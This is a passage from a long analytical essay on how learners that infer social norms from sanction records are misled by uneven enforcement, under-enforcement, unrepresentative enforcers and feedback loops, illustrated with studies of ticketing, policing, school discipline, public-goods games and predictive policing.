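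Statisticians call a quantity *unidentified* when different values of it would produce exactly the same data. The number of loiterers in B is unidentified here. Since neither chance can exceed 100 per cent, any number from 48 to 1,000 fits the log. Ten more years of entries would pin down the rate of sanctions very precisely and still leave the three factors tangled. (If either chance is zero, the log stays empty however many people break the rule, as happens with rules that nobody enforces.)

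Different data would help. A headcount from the footage would distinguish 100 loiterers from 320. The length of each sanctioned stay would show whether guards hold B to a stricter rule, for example by moving its members on after fifteen minutes but never moving a member of A on before an hour. To tell whether guards missed loiterers or chose to let them off, the learner would need a record of every loiterer whom a guard saw and let pass. Enforcers rarely supply such details. Wynn and colleagues point out that people often sanction by silence, avoidance or exclusion, without indicating which rule was broken.

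Some learners cannot distinguish uneven enforcement of one rule from a separate rule for each group. The Classifier Norm Model, described earlier, in effect counts an act as disapproved if it is punished more often than average. If its record contains only these 200 loiterers, 63 of whom were sanctioned, the average is 31.5 per cent. B's rate of 48 per cent is above that and A's 15 per cent is below. If the data also include group membership, the classifier will learn that loitering is forbidden to B and allowed for A, even though the guards' rule forbids it to both.

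### Measuring unequal punishment

How often enforcers notice a violation depends partly on how they look for it. In *Visible or Covert?* (2026), a study of ticket inspections on public transport, plainclothes inspectors recorded 0.61 incidents per hour and uniformed inspectors recorded 0.41. The two groups worked on different lines, so clothing may not explain the whole gap. But a learner that saw only the incidents would attribute the whole gap to the passengers.

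Speeding is one of the few offences for which researchers have measured violations separately from punishment. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) matched more than 19 million location readings from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida with the state's records of speeding violations. Racial and ethnic minority drivers were 24 to 33 per cent more likely to get a ticket than white drivers travelling at the same speed. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025) reports that the researchers found no discernible difference in how the groups drove. A learner that had only the tickets and assumed even enforcement would wrongly infer that minority drivers speed more.

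This design measures the number of violations, but the headline figure still combines the other two factors, so it doesn't show whether officers pulled minority drivers over more often or let white drivers off with a warning more often. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre in Chicago, also cautions that the findings may not hold beyond Lyft's drivers or Florida.

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2022), in *When Harry Fired Sally*, studied the last factor, what happens to people after their misconduct comes to light. They followed the careers of more than 1.2 million men and women in the American financial advisory industry. After an incident of misconduct, women were 20 per cent more likely than men to lose their jobs and 30 per cent less likely to find new ones, even though their misconduct was 20 per cent less costly and they were much less likely to reoffend. Differences in occupation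 and productivity didn't explain the gap either. It was smaller at firms with more female managers, and the pattern was similar for men from ethnic minorities, so Egan and colleagues conclude that managers are more forgiving towards people of their own gender or ethnic group.

Even this study only covers misconduct that somebody recorded. If clients and firms report women for smaller offences than they report men for, women's recorded offences will look less costly on average, and part of the unfairness will have occurred before any offence was recorded.

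Schools allow a closer comparison, because two pupils can break the same rule in the same incident. *Disparities and Discrimination in Student Discipline by Race and Family Income* (Barrett, McEachin and colleagues, 2021) examines suspensions in Louisiana. Black pupils received longer suspensions than white pupils for the same type of offence, but some fights are much worse than others, which could explain the difference. The researchers therefore looked at fights between a Black pupil and a white pupil, and adjusted for differences such as whether it was a pupil's first offence. Black pupils still received longer suspensions, by about one extra day for every 20 fights.

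In *Racial discipline discrepancies in Louisiana schools*, the Fordham Institute, an education think tank, objected that this amounts to about 25 minutes of missed school per fight, which is unlikely to keep anyone out of college. That seems right for this gap, but the comparison holds the first two factors fixed, since both pupils were in the fight and the school noticed it. It leaves out any tendency to overlook fights among white pupils, as well as the difference between strict and lenient schools. Brookings' *Discipline disparities and discrimination in schools*, a summary by one of the researchers, attributes a sizeable share of the overall racial gap in suspensions to differences between schools in the same district.

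Small differences at each stage also multiply. The guards in the shopping centre notice B's loiterers twice as often as A's and are 1.6 times as likely to act on what they notice, so a loiterer from B is 3.2 times as likely to be sanctioned.

### How police records can hide bias

A record can even make biased enforcers look lenient towards the people they target. Suppose police officers pass 1,000 white and 1,000 Black pedestrians, and 100 people in each group are doing something serious. The officers stop all 200 of them, plus 300 Black pedestrians who are doing nothing serious. They stop no white pedestrians who are doing nothing serious. They use force on 20 of the 100 white people they stop, 30 of the 100 Black people who were doing something serious, and 15 of the other 300 Black people they stop.

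The officers used force on 45 Black pedestrians, and they would have used it on only 20 if those pedestrians had been white. But police records contain only the stops, and they show force in 20 per cent of stops of white people and in about 11 per cent (45 of 400) of stops of Black people. An analyst using these records would wrongly conclude that the police go easier on Black people.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, analyse this problem and derive a correction. Write ρ (rho) for the share of stops of Black people that officers would not have made had the person been white. Then

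true gap = recorded gap + ρ × (rate of force in stops of white people)

In the example, ρ is 300 / 400 = 0.75 and the recorded gap is 11.25 − 20 = −8.75 percentage points. The true gap is −8.75 + 0.75 × 20 = 6.25 points, and 6.25 per cent of 400 stops is 25, the difference between 45 and 20. The ordinary comparison is wrong because it assumes officers would also have stopped a white person in all 400 cases, when in 300 of them they would not have.

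Finding ρ is the hard part. Knox and colleagues show that police records fit almost any value of it, because no entry records what the officer would have done with somebody else. They had to use evidence from other research. One source compared how often stops in New York turned up evidence of the suspected crime, which was 3.8 per cent of the time for white people and 2.5 per cent for Black people in similar circumstances. If justified stops of Black people succeed at the white rate, discriminatory stops must make up at least 34 per cent of all stops of Black people to bring the average down to 2.5 per cent, even if they never find anything. A different method, based on earlier arrest rates, gave 32 per cent.

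Knox and colleagues applied the lower figure to New York police data from 2003 to 2013, which cover about 5 million stops. An ordinary analysis implied that 10 per cent of uses of force against Black and Hispanic people would not have happened if those people had been white. With the correction, the share was 39 per cent. In February 2026, they published a corrigendum because one table had used 35 instead of 32 per cent for Black civilians. They reported that no conclusion changed.

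The 39 per cent figure depends on assumptions the records can't confirm. The most demanding is that officers meet Black and white people in comparable situations, once an analyst allows for the recorded circumstances. Another is that officers never stop a white person they would have ignored if that person had been Black. Knox and colleagues defend both assumptions but grant that reasonable people can disagree about them. The figure is still more credible than the ordinary 10 per cent estimate, which requires the same assumptions and also assumes that officers never discriminate in choosing whom to stop.

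The shopping centre's log could mislead a learner in the same way. If the guards approach members of B over minor matters and mostly just warn them, but approach members of A only for serious trouble and usually eject them, the log will show a higher rate of ejections for A. A company that checked its guards' fairness by comparing these rates would judge them favourably.

### When the bias reverses

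*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) argues that, contrary to common belief, a model trained on biased decisions does not necessarily inherit the bias. Under some conditions, the more biased the enforcers are against a group, the better the model treats that group, an effect the paper calls bias reversal.

Suppose the guards search bags for stolen goods. Half of each group looks nervous, but the log doesn't record this. In both groups, 8 per cent of nervous visitors and 2 per cent of calm ones are carrying stolen goods, so the overall rate in each group is 5 per cent. The guards search everyone in B but only the nervous members of A. The centre then trains a model on the results, and the model's predictions for each group depend on what the centre trains it to predict.

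| What the model learns to predict | Visitors in the training data | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a search finds stolen goods | Only those searched | 8% | 5% |
| Whether the guards search someone | Everyone | 50% | 100% |
| Whether the guards search someone and find stolen goods | Everyone | 4% | 5% |

In the first row the bias has reversed. The guards harassed B, but a robot using this model would search A instead. The guards searched everybody in B, so their sample of B is accurate, while their sample of A contains only the people who looked most suspicious. In the other two rows the model inherits the guards' bias.

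Rambachan and Roth prove the general result in a few lines. For people with given recorded features, the model's prediction is

μ + (average of *u* among those searched)

where μ is the true average risk and *u* is the extra risk, positive or negative, that an officer perceives in a particular person from signs the data leave out. Officers search anyone whose total risk, μ + *u*, reaches a bar. Bias lowers the bar for one group, so more people with a low *u* enter the data, and the prediction for that group falls towards μ.

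The proof depends on several conditions. The data must show the outcome only for people the enforcers chose to search (*selective labels*), and the model must train on those people alone. The enforcers must discriminate by setting a lower threshold for searching one group, while still ranking people's risk sensibly within that group. They must act on information that the data lack, such as nervousness. The search results must also be accurate, which they won't be if officers plant evidence or ignore what they find on white people. Rambachan and Roth claim only that more bias in the searches makes the resulting model more favourable to the group they target, not that the model is fair.

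They tested the idea on over 350,000 searches from New York stops between 2008 and 2013. They hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model, to stand in for nervousness, then deleted some searches to simulate police forces with different degrees of bias. As the simulated bias against African Americans grew, the first model placed fewer of them in the riskier half of its predictions, while the other two models placed more of them there. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found in simulations of Baltimore that the direction can also depend on the algorithm and the kind of crime.

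Bias reversal gives little reason to expect norm learners to avoid the bias in enforcement. A bag search has a result that doesn't depend on the guard's opinion, since the goods are either there or not, but telling someone off for loitering doesn't reveal whether they deserved it. A norm learner usually predicts the sanction itself, so it inherits the bias, like the model in the second row of the table. A learner that treats every unpunished act as approved, as the Classifier Norm Model does, fills in the missing cases with zeros, much like the model in the third row.

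The same problem affects any model trained to predict an outcome that depends on enforcement. COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, learned from data on who was arrested again. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that it is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending. People in heavily policed neighbourhoods are more likely to be arrested again, but that doesn't mean they commit more crimes. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes a similar problem in medicine, where poor care leaves illnesses undiagnosed, so a model trained on diagnoses underestimates how ill the neglected patients are.

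### Recent models and tests

Rambachan and Roth's result depends on missing information, which is also a problem in medical research. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) studies models that predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, from an electrocardiogram. Only patients whom doctors send for testing get a definite diagnosis, and doctors choose them partly on clinical information that the electrocardiogram doesn't contain. What the model can learn about the disease therefore depends on how doctors choose patients as well as on what the electrocardiogram shows. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) covers cases such as lending, where a bank sees repayments only from the people it accepted. In one of its examples, training on the accepted cases alone can produce a model arbitrarily far from the right one, so more of the same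 data wouldn't fix the error.

Researchers who test norm learning haven't yet studied this problem as much. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a language model in a simulated café, shop or post office with a hidden, arbitrary rule. Anyone who breaks the rule immediately gets a red cross that everyone can see. The strongest model finished its task without breaking the rule in 55.3 per cent of tests. Of the three factors, the two chances are both set at 100 per cent, so the number of sanctions always equals the number of violations. This simplification is reasonable for testing whether models can learn an unfamiliar norm at all, which they evidently still struggle to do.

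But a model that mastered this test might draw the wrong conclusion about the shopping centre. Some of the 50 rules in NormGym reserve doors or seats for one of three social groups, which the simulation marks by shirt colour. In the simulation, if one group gets sanctions for an act and another doesn't, the only possible explanation is a rule that treats the groups differently. A model that had learned this well would be inclined to infer a stricter rule for B from 15 sanctions for A and 48 for B. A version of the test in which the other agents overlook some violations, and overlook more of them for one shirt colour, would show whether models can distinguish unequal rules from unequal enforcement.

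*Automated Call for Action* (2026) describes a more cautious design for enforcing environmental law. The system screens individual pollution events against a company's permit. It also receives citizen complaints, but its designers use these as context rather than as training labels. They cite Chinese data in which inspectors could not verify about a quarter of complaints, and the number of complaints varied with income and internet access. A factory near a poor village may draw far fewer complaints than one near a rich suburb that pollutes just as much. The design works because a permit sets a standard that doesn't depend on who complains, but a system that must learn the rules from sanctions has no such text to check against.

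### What the repairs can and can't do

The simplest repair is to delete the column that records each person's group. In the loitering example, the guards sanctioned 63 of 200 loiterers, so a learner trained without that column predicts a 31.5 per cent chance of sanction for every loiterer. It can no longer learn a rule that mentions B.

A learner that isn't told which group people belong to can still learn to predict sanctions unequally. Suppose 90 of B's loiterers stand by the bus stop and 10 by the fountain, and the numbers are reversed for A. The guards then sanction about 45 per cent of the loiterers by the bus stop and 18 per cent of those by the fountain. A learner that knows only the location will predict, on average, a 42 per cent chance of a sanction for B's loiterers and 21 per cent for A's. This narrows the gap from 33 percentage points to 21. Rambachan and Roth show that if a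 model can reconstruct the group perfectly from the other features, deleting the label changes nothing. If it can reconstruct the group only in part, biased enforcement can widen or narrow the gap between groups.

Bias in the speeding tickets can spread to other decisions even without a label for race. American insurers usually raise premiums after a ticket, so a pricing model with no data on race will still charge minority drivers more for the same driving. Deleting the label also makes the problem harder to find, because nobody can compare 15 per cent with 48 without knowing who was in A and who was in B.

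Another approach is to keep the label, treat the sanction rates as unknown, and work out a range for the number of loiterers in each group. The log alone allows anything from 15 to 1,000 in A and from 48 to 1,000 in B, which is too wide to be useful. Suppose the head of security is confident that the guards sanction between 10 and 30 per cent of loitering in either group. Then A has between 50 and 150 loiterers and B has between 160 and 480, so B must loiter more. But this conclusion is false, because the guards actually sanction 48 per cent of B's loitering, which is above the range he gave. If he had said 10 to 50 per cent, the ranges would be 30 to 150 and 96 to 480. These include the true numbers, but they overlap, so the learner can't tell which group loiters more.

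A learner can also calculate how uneven enforcement would have to be to explain the whole difference. Here the guards would have to be 3.2 times as likely to sanction a loiterer from B. That is far more than the 24 to 33 per cent found for speeding tickets, though we don't know whether shopping-centre guards resemble the Florida Highway Patrol. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points to statistical methods that correct for measurement error and for selectively missing outcomes. These methods have a similar limit, since they require knowing why the data are missing or wrong, and the log doesn't contain that information.

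The best remedy is to measure conduct independently of the enforcers, as the Lyft study did. Knox and colleagues propose something similar for traffic stops. Highway cameras already photograph passing cars, and researchers could match the number plates with police records to see whom officers let pass as well as whom they stopped. With the total number of encounters with each group, and under Knox and colleagues' other assumptions, researchers could estimate the average effect of race on the use of force without guessing ρ.

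This works best for conduct that a machine can measure, such as speed. To count loiterers on the footage, somebody has to decide who was loitering and who was waiting for a friend, and that person may judge A and B differently, just as the guards did. A camera cannot establish whether a colleague was "abrasive". The comparison also takes the location of the police as given. Knox and colleagues caution that officers could treat everyone they meet alike and still produce a racially biased pattern if commanders send more of them to minority neighbourhoods.

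Suppose, though, that the centre recovers its footage and the count is sound. The learner then has data showing that 100 people in each group loitered, and that the guards sanctioned 15 per cent of them in A and 48 per cent in B. It still needs a sanction rate for the robot. If the robot treats everyone as the guards treated A, it will sanction 30 of the 200 loiterers, and if it treats everyone as they treated B, it will sanction 96. A robot that detects and sanctions every loiterer will sanction all 200, which treats the groups equally but more harshly than the guards treated either. The right choice depends on how much harm loitering does, which neither the log nor the footage measures.

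## Whose disapproval gets recorded, and what goes unpunished

The guards made every decision recorded in the shopping centre's log. Nobody asked the shoppers whether loitering bothered them, so even a log that included every loiterer would reflect only the guards' judgement. Enforcement records in general reflect the views of people who had the chance to sanction somebody, and some people get that chance far more often than others.

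### Five residents and eighty decisions

Suppose 100 people live in a block of flats. Five of them sit on the management committee, walk the corridors and answer complaints, while the other 95 only occasionally see what a neighbour does. A learner receives a log of 100 decisions about whether to object when someone dries laundry on the balcony. The five committee members all dislike the laundry, so they objected in all 80 of the decisions they made. None of the other residents mind it, so they let it pass in the remaining 20. Objections make up 80 per cent of the log, although only 5 per cent of the residents disapprove.

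The figure in the log is a weighted average:

recorded disapproval = sum over all residents of (share of the decisions they made) × (how often they object)

Each of the five committee members made 16 of the 100 decisions, so their combined share is 5 × 0.16 = 0.80. With equal shares it would be 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. The other residents made about 0.21 decisions each on average, so the power to enforce in effect gives a committee member roughly 76 times as many votes as a neighbour.

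Online communities have a similar structure. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* describes forum moderators, who can do anything from politely asking a member to stop to banning them. A learner trained on a forum's moderation log will mostly learn what the moderators dislike. The paper also cautions against trying to align AI with a single set of values, because one group may end up imposing its values on others. A learner that pools all the decisions in a log can impose one group's values even if nobody intends it to.

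If the log names who made each decision, the learner can average each person's rate of objection, but this doesn't bring the figure down to 5 per cent. At most 20 ordinary residents made the remaining 20 decisions, so at least 75 residents never appear in the log. If 20 ordinary residents do appear, 5 of the 25 people in the log disapprove, which is 20 per cent. If only four ordinary residents made all 20 decisions, the figure is 5 out of 9, or 56 per cent. To find out that 95 per cent of the building doesn't mind the laundry, somebody would have to ask the residents who never had occasion to react to it.

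Even a learner that knew the true figure of 5 per cent would know only how many people object. Suppose the act is parking across the entrance ramp, and the five who object are the building's wheelchair users. The other 95 residents just walk round the car, but their indifference is a poor reason to park there. If 95 residents objected to a family's religion and five didn't, a learner that counted people would adopt a norm against the family.

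A learner can predict fairly well what will happen to someone who hangs out a shirt by counting decisions. If it can reach everyone in the building, it can also estimate opinion there fairly well by counting people. To judge whether anyone should stop hanging out shirts, it would also need to know whom this affects and how badly.

### Reading silence

The Classifier Norm Model treats silence as approval. This is more reasonable when someone has seen the act, as when a neighbour passes the laundry without comment, but many wrongs never come to the attention of anyone who could punish them. A learner that treats silence as approval will therefore make its worst mistakes where the victims have nobody looking out for them.

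A department store, for example, pays guards to stop people stealing its goods. Suppose the same store rounds down its cleaners' hours and pays them for less time than they work. This is a form of wage theft, the failure to pay workers what the law or their contract entitles them to, which is common in the United States, particularly among low-paid workers. But nobody monitors the payroll. A cleaner who notices the shortfall has to complain to the manager who sets her shifts, and she may not complain at all if she is undocumented. A learner that sees both the security log and the payslips will find that the store often punishes theft from itself but hardly ever theft from its cleaners.

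Suppose the learner in the store starts with a 20 per cent probability that a norm forbids underpayment, and uses the robot's figures from the shopping centre, including the rate at which enforcers notice violations, which was half of all cases. Each unpunished case then multiplies the odds by 0.57 / 0.95 = 0.6, and after ten cases the probability has fallen to about 0.15 per cent. If enforcers actually notice only one case of underpayment in a hundred, and the learner used that rate instead, each unpunished case would multiply the odds by about 0.992, and after ten cases the probability would still be 19 per cent. If the store ran its shift system with the mistaken learner, the software might report a missing lipstick but also round down a cleaner's hours.

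*Under-enforcement* means leaving violations of a norm largely unsanctioned, often when the victims have little power. Natapoff (2006), in *Underenforcement*, was one of the few legal scholars to study it across a range of non-white-collar crimes. In passages quoted by Tuerkheimer (2016), in *Underenforcement as Unequal Protection*, Natapoff argues that the state takes part in contests over resources and power by choosing where to withhold enforcement, and that the losers are people who can't command its full support. She adds that weak and excessive enforcement often occur together, although people tend to think of them as opposites.

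Tuerkheimer, who writes about rape, argues that police neglect usually results from undervaluing the harm of a particular crime, harm to a particular group, or both. Most victims of sexual assault never report it, and bias affects which reports the police pursue. A learner that knew from surveys how common sexual assault is, and from court files how rarely anyone is punished for it, would conclude that it is largely permitted. The feminist legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon came close to this conclusion in 1987, in a passage Tuerkheimer quotes, when she wrote that sexual abuse of women is as much allowed in practice as it is forbidden in law. MacKinnon meant this as an accusation, but a learner that adopts the norms it finds would use it as a guide to conduct.

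Tuerkheimer argues that the framers of the Equal Protection Clause, added to the US Constitution after the Civil War, were chiefly concerned with states that failed to protect Black citizens from private violence. A learner that studied the court files of such a state would have found many unpunished attacks on Black people, and might have inferred that the community had no rule against such attacks.

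Under-enforcement and over-enforcement can also affect the same people. Tuerkheimer (2018), discussing the legal scholar James Forman's work, describes marginalised Americans who got too little response from the state when they were victims of crime and too much punishment when they were offenders. Such people appear in the records often as offenders and seldom as victims, so a learner would have plenty of evidence about what they must not do to others but very little about what others must not do to them.

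*The Injustice of Under-Policing in America* reports that the United States has roughly three people behind bars for every police officer, while the rest of the developed world has about three and a half officers for every person behind bars. The essay argues that America relies too heavily on long sentences and too little on police. If having fewer officers also means that fewer crimes are punished, a learner would judge Americans very strict by the length of prison sentences but rather tolerant by the share of crimes punished.

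Some failures to punish the guilty are justified, though, and Laufer and Hughes (2016) use the term "justice remainders" for these as well as the unjustified ones. A police officer who lets off a man caught speeding to get his injured child to hospital leaves the same gap in the record as one who ignores a rape.

A government may have good reason to pass a law and not enforce it. Miceli and Mungan (2021), in *A Theory of Unenforced Laws*, model a government that can leave a harmful act legal, ban it and enforce the ban, or ban it without enforcing the ban. If some people obey any law once they hear of it, an unenforced ban can be the best choice, because it prevents some harm without the cost of policing. The government then disapproves of the act but never punishes anyone for it. Dewey, Woll and Ronconi, in *The Political Economy of Law Enforcement*, also question whether incomplete enforcement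 must reflect weak institutions or corruption. A city might tolerate unlicensed street vendors, for instance, so that poor families can earn a living.

A learner that treated every unpunished act as a hidden injustice would make mistakes. Enforcers can help by saying openly which acts they choose not to punish. *Prosecutorial Reform and The Myth of Individualized Enforcement* (2025) disputes the common belief that American prosecutors decide each case on its particular facts rather than by general criteria. Some reformist prosecutors have adopted open policies of not charging whole categories of offence. A learner could read the reasons for such a policy and check it against the cases. If an office is merely in the habit of going easy on certain defendants, the learner can see only the leniency, with no stated reason for it.

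### Groups that punish cooperators

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) found that whom players punish in laboratory games varies between societies. Research mentioned earlier suggests that players mostly punish those who let their partners down, but this isn't true everywhere. If it were, sanctions would at least fall on roughly the right people.

They ran the same experiment with 1,120 university students in 16 cities, including Boston, Copenhagen, Istanbul and Muscat. The students played anonymously in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the contributor got back less than half of it, but the group received 1.6 in total. If everyone contributed everything, each player would earn 32 tokens, compared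 with 20 if nobody contributed.

In one version of the game, the round ended there. In the other, players saw what everyone had contributed and could then assign each other up to ten deduction points. Each point cost the punisher one token and the target three. The groups played ten rounds of each version with the same members, and nobody learned who had punished them.

Herrmann and colleagues call a deduction *antisocial punishment* when its target had contributed at least as much as the punisher. It occurred in all 16 cities, but the students in Boston did little of it and those in Muscat did the most. In some cities players punished high contributors as harshly as low ones. Contributions tended to be lower in cities where antisocial punishment was heavier, with a rank correlation of −0.90 (−1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites). With punishment available, average contributions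 ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. In Melbourne they were 4.9 without punishment and 14.1 with it, but in Athens they were 6.4 without it and 5.7 with it.

Suppose three players in such a group contribute 2 tokens each and the fourth contributes 18. The project holds 24 tokens and pays 9.6 to each player, so the low contributors finish with 27.6 and the high contributor with 11.6. She assigns a punishment point to each of them, and each assigns one to her. A learner that sees three sanctions for contributing 18 and only one for each contribution of 2 would conclude that generosity is the worse offence. Counting people instead of decisions wouldn't help, because three different people objected to the generous contribution and only one objected to each of the small ones.

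Revenge is a likely motive in most of the cities. Players who had just lost tokens tended to punish more antisocially in the next round, perhaps because they guessed that the high contributors had punished them. Herrmann and colleagues also mention other possible motives, such as a taste for dominance, resentment of do-gooders, and a wish to make people contribute even more. A learner that recorded only contributions and deductions would treat punishments with any of these motives as the same disapproval.

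Antisocial punishment was also heavier in countries with a weaker rule of law, and in countries where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare-dodging. These are correlations across 16 groups of students, so they don't establish how shopkeepers or parents in those countries punish. They still give designers a reason to be careful about where they test, because most earlier experiments on this kind of punishment took place in cities where players rarely punished cooperators. If designers tested a norm learner only on students in Boston, sanctions could look like a reliable sign of bad conduct, but the learner could then learn the reverse from a group like the one in the example.

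### Learning whom a community obeys

Counting people also fails when a few people pressure everyone else into punishing, as the fanatics did in the model of unpopular norms. Some recent learners are designed to look for the person or body behind such agreement.

*Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) describes a normative module built for *generative agents*, programs in which a language model decides what to do. The paper focuses on "classification institutions", bodies such as a chief, a council of elders or a court that publicly sort behaviour into punishable and not punishable. Such a body helps because punishment works best when people agree on whom to punish. Once everyone else punishes what the chief calls punishable, no villager gains by following a different standard, just as no driver gains by ignoring a traffic light that everyone else obeys. Game theorists call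 this a *correlated equilibrium*.

In the experiments, a newcomer arrives in a village called Skymeadow, told to "be a good citizen". The villagers, whose behaviour the researchers programmed, can harvest five kinds of fruit. At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announce which fruit everyone should pick. Villagers criticise people who pick the wrong one, and the newcomer has to work out which chieftain, if any, the village follows.

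Before acting, the newcomer considers whether the community and each chieftain would criticise a choice. It keeps a weight for every chieftain and updates these weights with the Weighted Majority Algorithm, an established method for deciding how far to trust several advisers. In a standard version, all advisers start with equal weight, and each loses a fixed share of their remaining weight after every wrong prediction. If that share is one half, and one of two chieftains is wrong three times in a row while the other is always right, the first keeps an eighth of her starting weight and the second has about 89 per cent of the total.

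In the first experiment, the only chieftain called for apples, but the villagers ignored her and criticised anyone who obeyed. The newcomer with the module still picked apples when the village had one other inhabitant, but almost completely stopped when it had five. A comparison agent without the module kept picking many apples despite the criticism. The second experiment had several chieftains, and the villagers followed the one who called for apples. The newcomer picked apples at least 90 per cent of the time in every setting, while the comparison agent often failed to settle on them. The researchers ran each setting only three times, but the difference looks large enough to take seriously.

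Sarkar and colleagues call an institution "authoritative" if the group treats it that way, which in the experiments means that the villagers follow it. This definition helps a newcomer avoid criticism and keeps them from deferring to someone who has only a title. But authority in this sense differs from *legitimacy*, an enforcer's right to impose sanctions, which depends on how the enforcer gained its power and how fairly it uses that power.

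The first experiment could describe a village that sensibly ignores a self-appointed chieftain, or one that elected her but where a gang of banana growers now threatens anyone who follows her advice. In both cases, the newcomer would see the same harvests, hear the same criticism, and join the banana pickers. In the second experiment, it would give nearly all its weight to the apple chieftain whether she had won the villagers' trust or seized their food store.

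The villagers' stated reasons may not help much either. In a sample dialogue in the paper's appendix, they urge one another to respect the elders' wisdom and diversify the harvest, but then nearly all of them pick bananas.

Sarkar and colleagues suggest that an agent that predicts criticism and tries to avoid it will be better aligned with the community's values. This claim goes beyond their results, because people also avoid criticism from those they fear. They acknowledge that they haven't examined in detail what motivates agents to enforce and comply, and that agents could learn to manipulate such a system for antisocial purposes. They also told the agents that the community does better when everyone picks the same fruit, but the simulation doesn't model that benefit. The experiments therefore show that the newcomer can find out whom the villagers obey, but not whether obeying is good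 for the villagers.

### When people choose to hand over power

There can be good reasons for a few people to make most of the decisions. If the residents elected the five committee members to deal with the balconies, the other 95 have already had a say, and the committee's 80 decisions may deserve more weight than the 20 casual reactions. A magistrate who has heard both sides also knows more about a case than a passer-by, so a learner that gave their judgments equal weight would lose much of the advantage a trial has over gossip.

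Herrmann and colleagues argue that the damage done by antisocial punishment gives modern societies another reason to discourage revenge and leave punishment to the state. Sarkar and colleagues likewise argue that groups with a single recognised authority can keep cooperating when their circumstances or members change.

But the log of 80 decisions would look the same if the five had bullied their way onto the committee. A learner would need several other kinds of information in the log to tell the difference.

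| What the record would need | What a learner could find out from it |
|---|---|
| Who made each decision, including decisions to let something pass | How few people the disapproval comes from |
| How they got the power, who had a vote, and who can remove them | Whether the community gave them the power and can take it back |
| What their mandate covers | Whether residents who elected them to repair the lift also gave them a say over laundry |
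| The reasons they gave, and whether the accused could reply | Whether they judged the case or acted on a grudge |
| Complaints and appeals, including those they rejected | Which mistakes they corrected and whose complaints they ignored |

Some legal systems already collect part of this. Brown notes in *Criminal Enforcement Redundancy* that crime victims in England and much of Europe can request a review of a decision not to prosecute. Each request documents a case that would otherwise have ended without further record. But requests come only from victims who went to the authorities and trust them enough to go back, and the underpaid cleaner may not be one of them.

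Who could vote matters as much as whether there was an election. Voters in the segregated American South elected their sheriffs, but officials kept most Black residents from voting. A record that listed these sheriffs only as "elected" would have made them look like the choice of everyone they policed.

Even a complete record of this kind is better evidence for the enforcer's authority than for the rule. The court that convicted Alan Turing of gross indecency in 1952 was lawful. It applied an Act of Parliament, and voters could have replaced the members of Parliament who left that Act in force. A learner that gave extra weight to lawful and accountable enforcers would have given extra weight to the law against gross indecency.

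## When the learner also enforces

Once the company sends the robot out on patrol, its interventions go into the log with the guards'. If the company retrains the robot on that log every year, the robot learns partly from its own interventions, and a bias it picked up from the guards can grow even if the guards never act unfairly again. Researchers worked out how this happens in *predictive policing*, which uses past crime records to decide where to send officers.

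### Two districts and an urn

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model a city with one officer and two districts, here called North and South. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in North and a black ball for each one in South. Each morning the police draw a ball, send the officer to the matching district, and put the ball back. If the officer sees a crime there, the police add another ball of the same colour. Any crimes in the other district that day go unrecorded.

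Suppose one visit in ten turns up a crime in either district, but the urn starts with six red balls for North and four black ones for South. Over the next 100 days, North gets 60 visits on average and South gets 40, so the officer finds about six crimes in North and four in South. The record is now 12 to 8, so North's share is still 60 per cent. The new entries seem to confirm the old ones, although a visit is equally likely to turn up a crime in either district.

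Early luck also affects the outcome of any single run. Ensign and colleagues show that when crime rates are equal, the long-run split is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If it held one of each, every split is equally likely, including one in which the officer goes to North 95 per cent of the time.

Unequal crime rates make things worse. Suppose a visit to South turns up a crime 20 per cent of the time and a visit to North still 10 per cent. Ensign and colleagues assume the goal is to match each district's share of police to its share of crime, so South should get 67 per cent of the patrols. The table shows average results when each district starts with ten records and 100 patrols go out in each round.

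| Round | Patrols in North | Patrols in South | Total records, North | Total records, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 15 | 20 |
| 2 | 43 | 57 | 19 | 31 |
| 3 | 38 | 62 | 23 | 44 |
| 4 | 35 | 65 | 27 | 57 |
| 5 | 32 | 68 | 30 | 71 |

South's share of the patrols passes its proper level in the fifth round and keeps growing. It reaches about 92 per cent after a hundred rounds, and in the long run South gets all of the patrols. The same thing happens, more slowly, with crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent. This happens because the system counts the crimes it finds without allowing for how many patrols it took to find them.

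Reports from residents help because people can call the police from a district that no officer is visiting. If residents in both districts report accurately, and their reports count as much as the officers' own discoveries, South's share in this example settles at about 73 per cent, which is still too high but much closer to 67 than to 100.

As a correction, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some records of the crimes officers discover, and a larger share of them where patrols are frequent. Suppose 90 patrols go to South and 10 to North, and they find 18 crimes in South and one in North. The police then discard 90 per cent of the South records and 10 per cent of the North ones, which leaves 1.8 and 0.9 on average, the true ratio of two to one. Survey statisticians do much the same when they give less weight to people they were more likely to interview.

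This correction stops the bias from growing, but it doesn't remove bias in what officers record once they arrive. If they write up the same conduct twice as often in South, the corrected system will keep sending two-thirds of the patrols there even if people in both districts behave alike. Ensign and colleagues assume that officers discover crime and residents report it at its true rate, and they concede that their solution might fail otherwise.

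### Oakland and after

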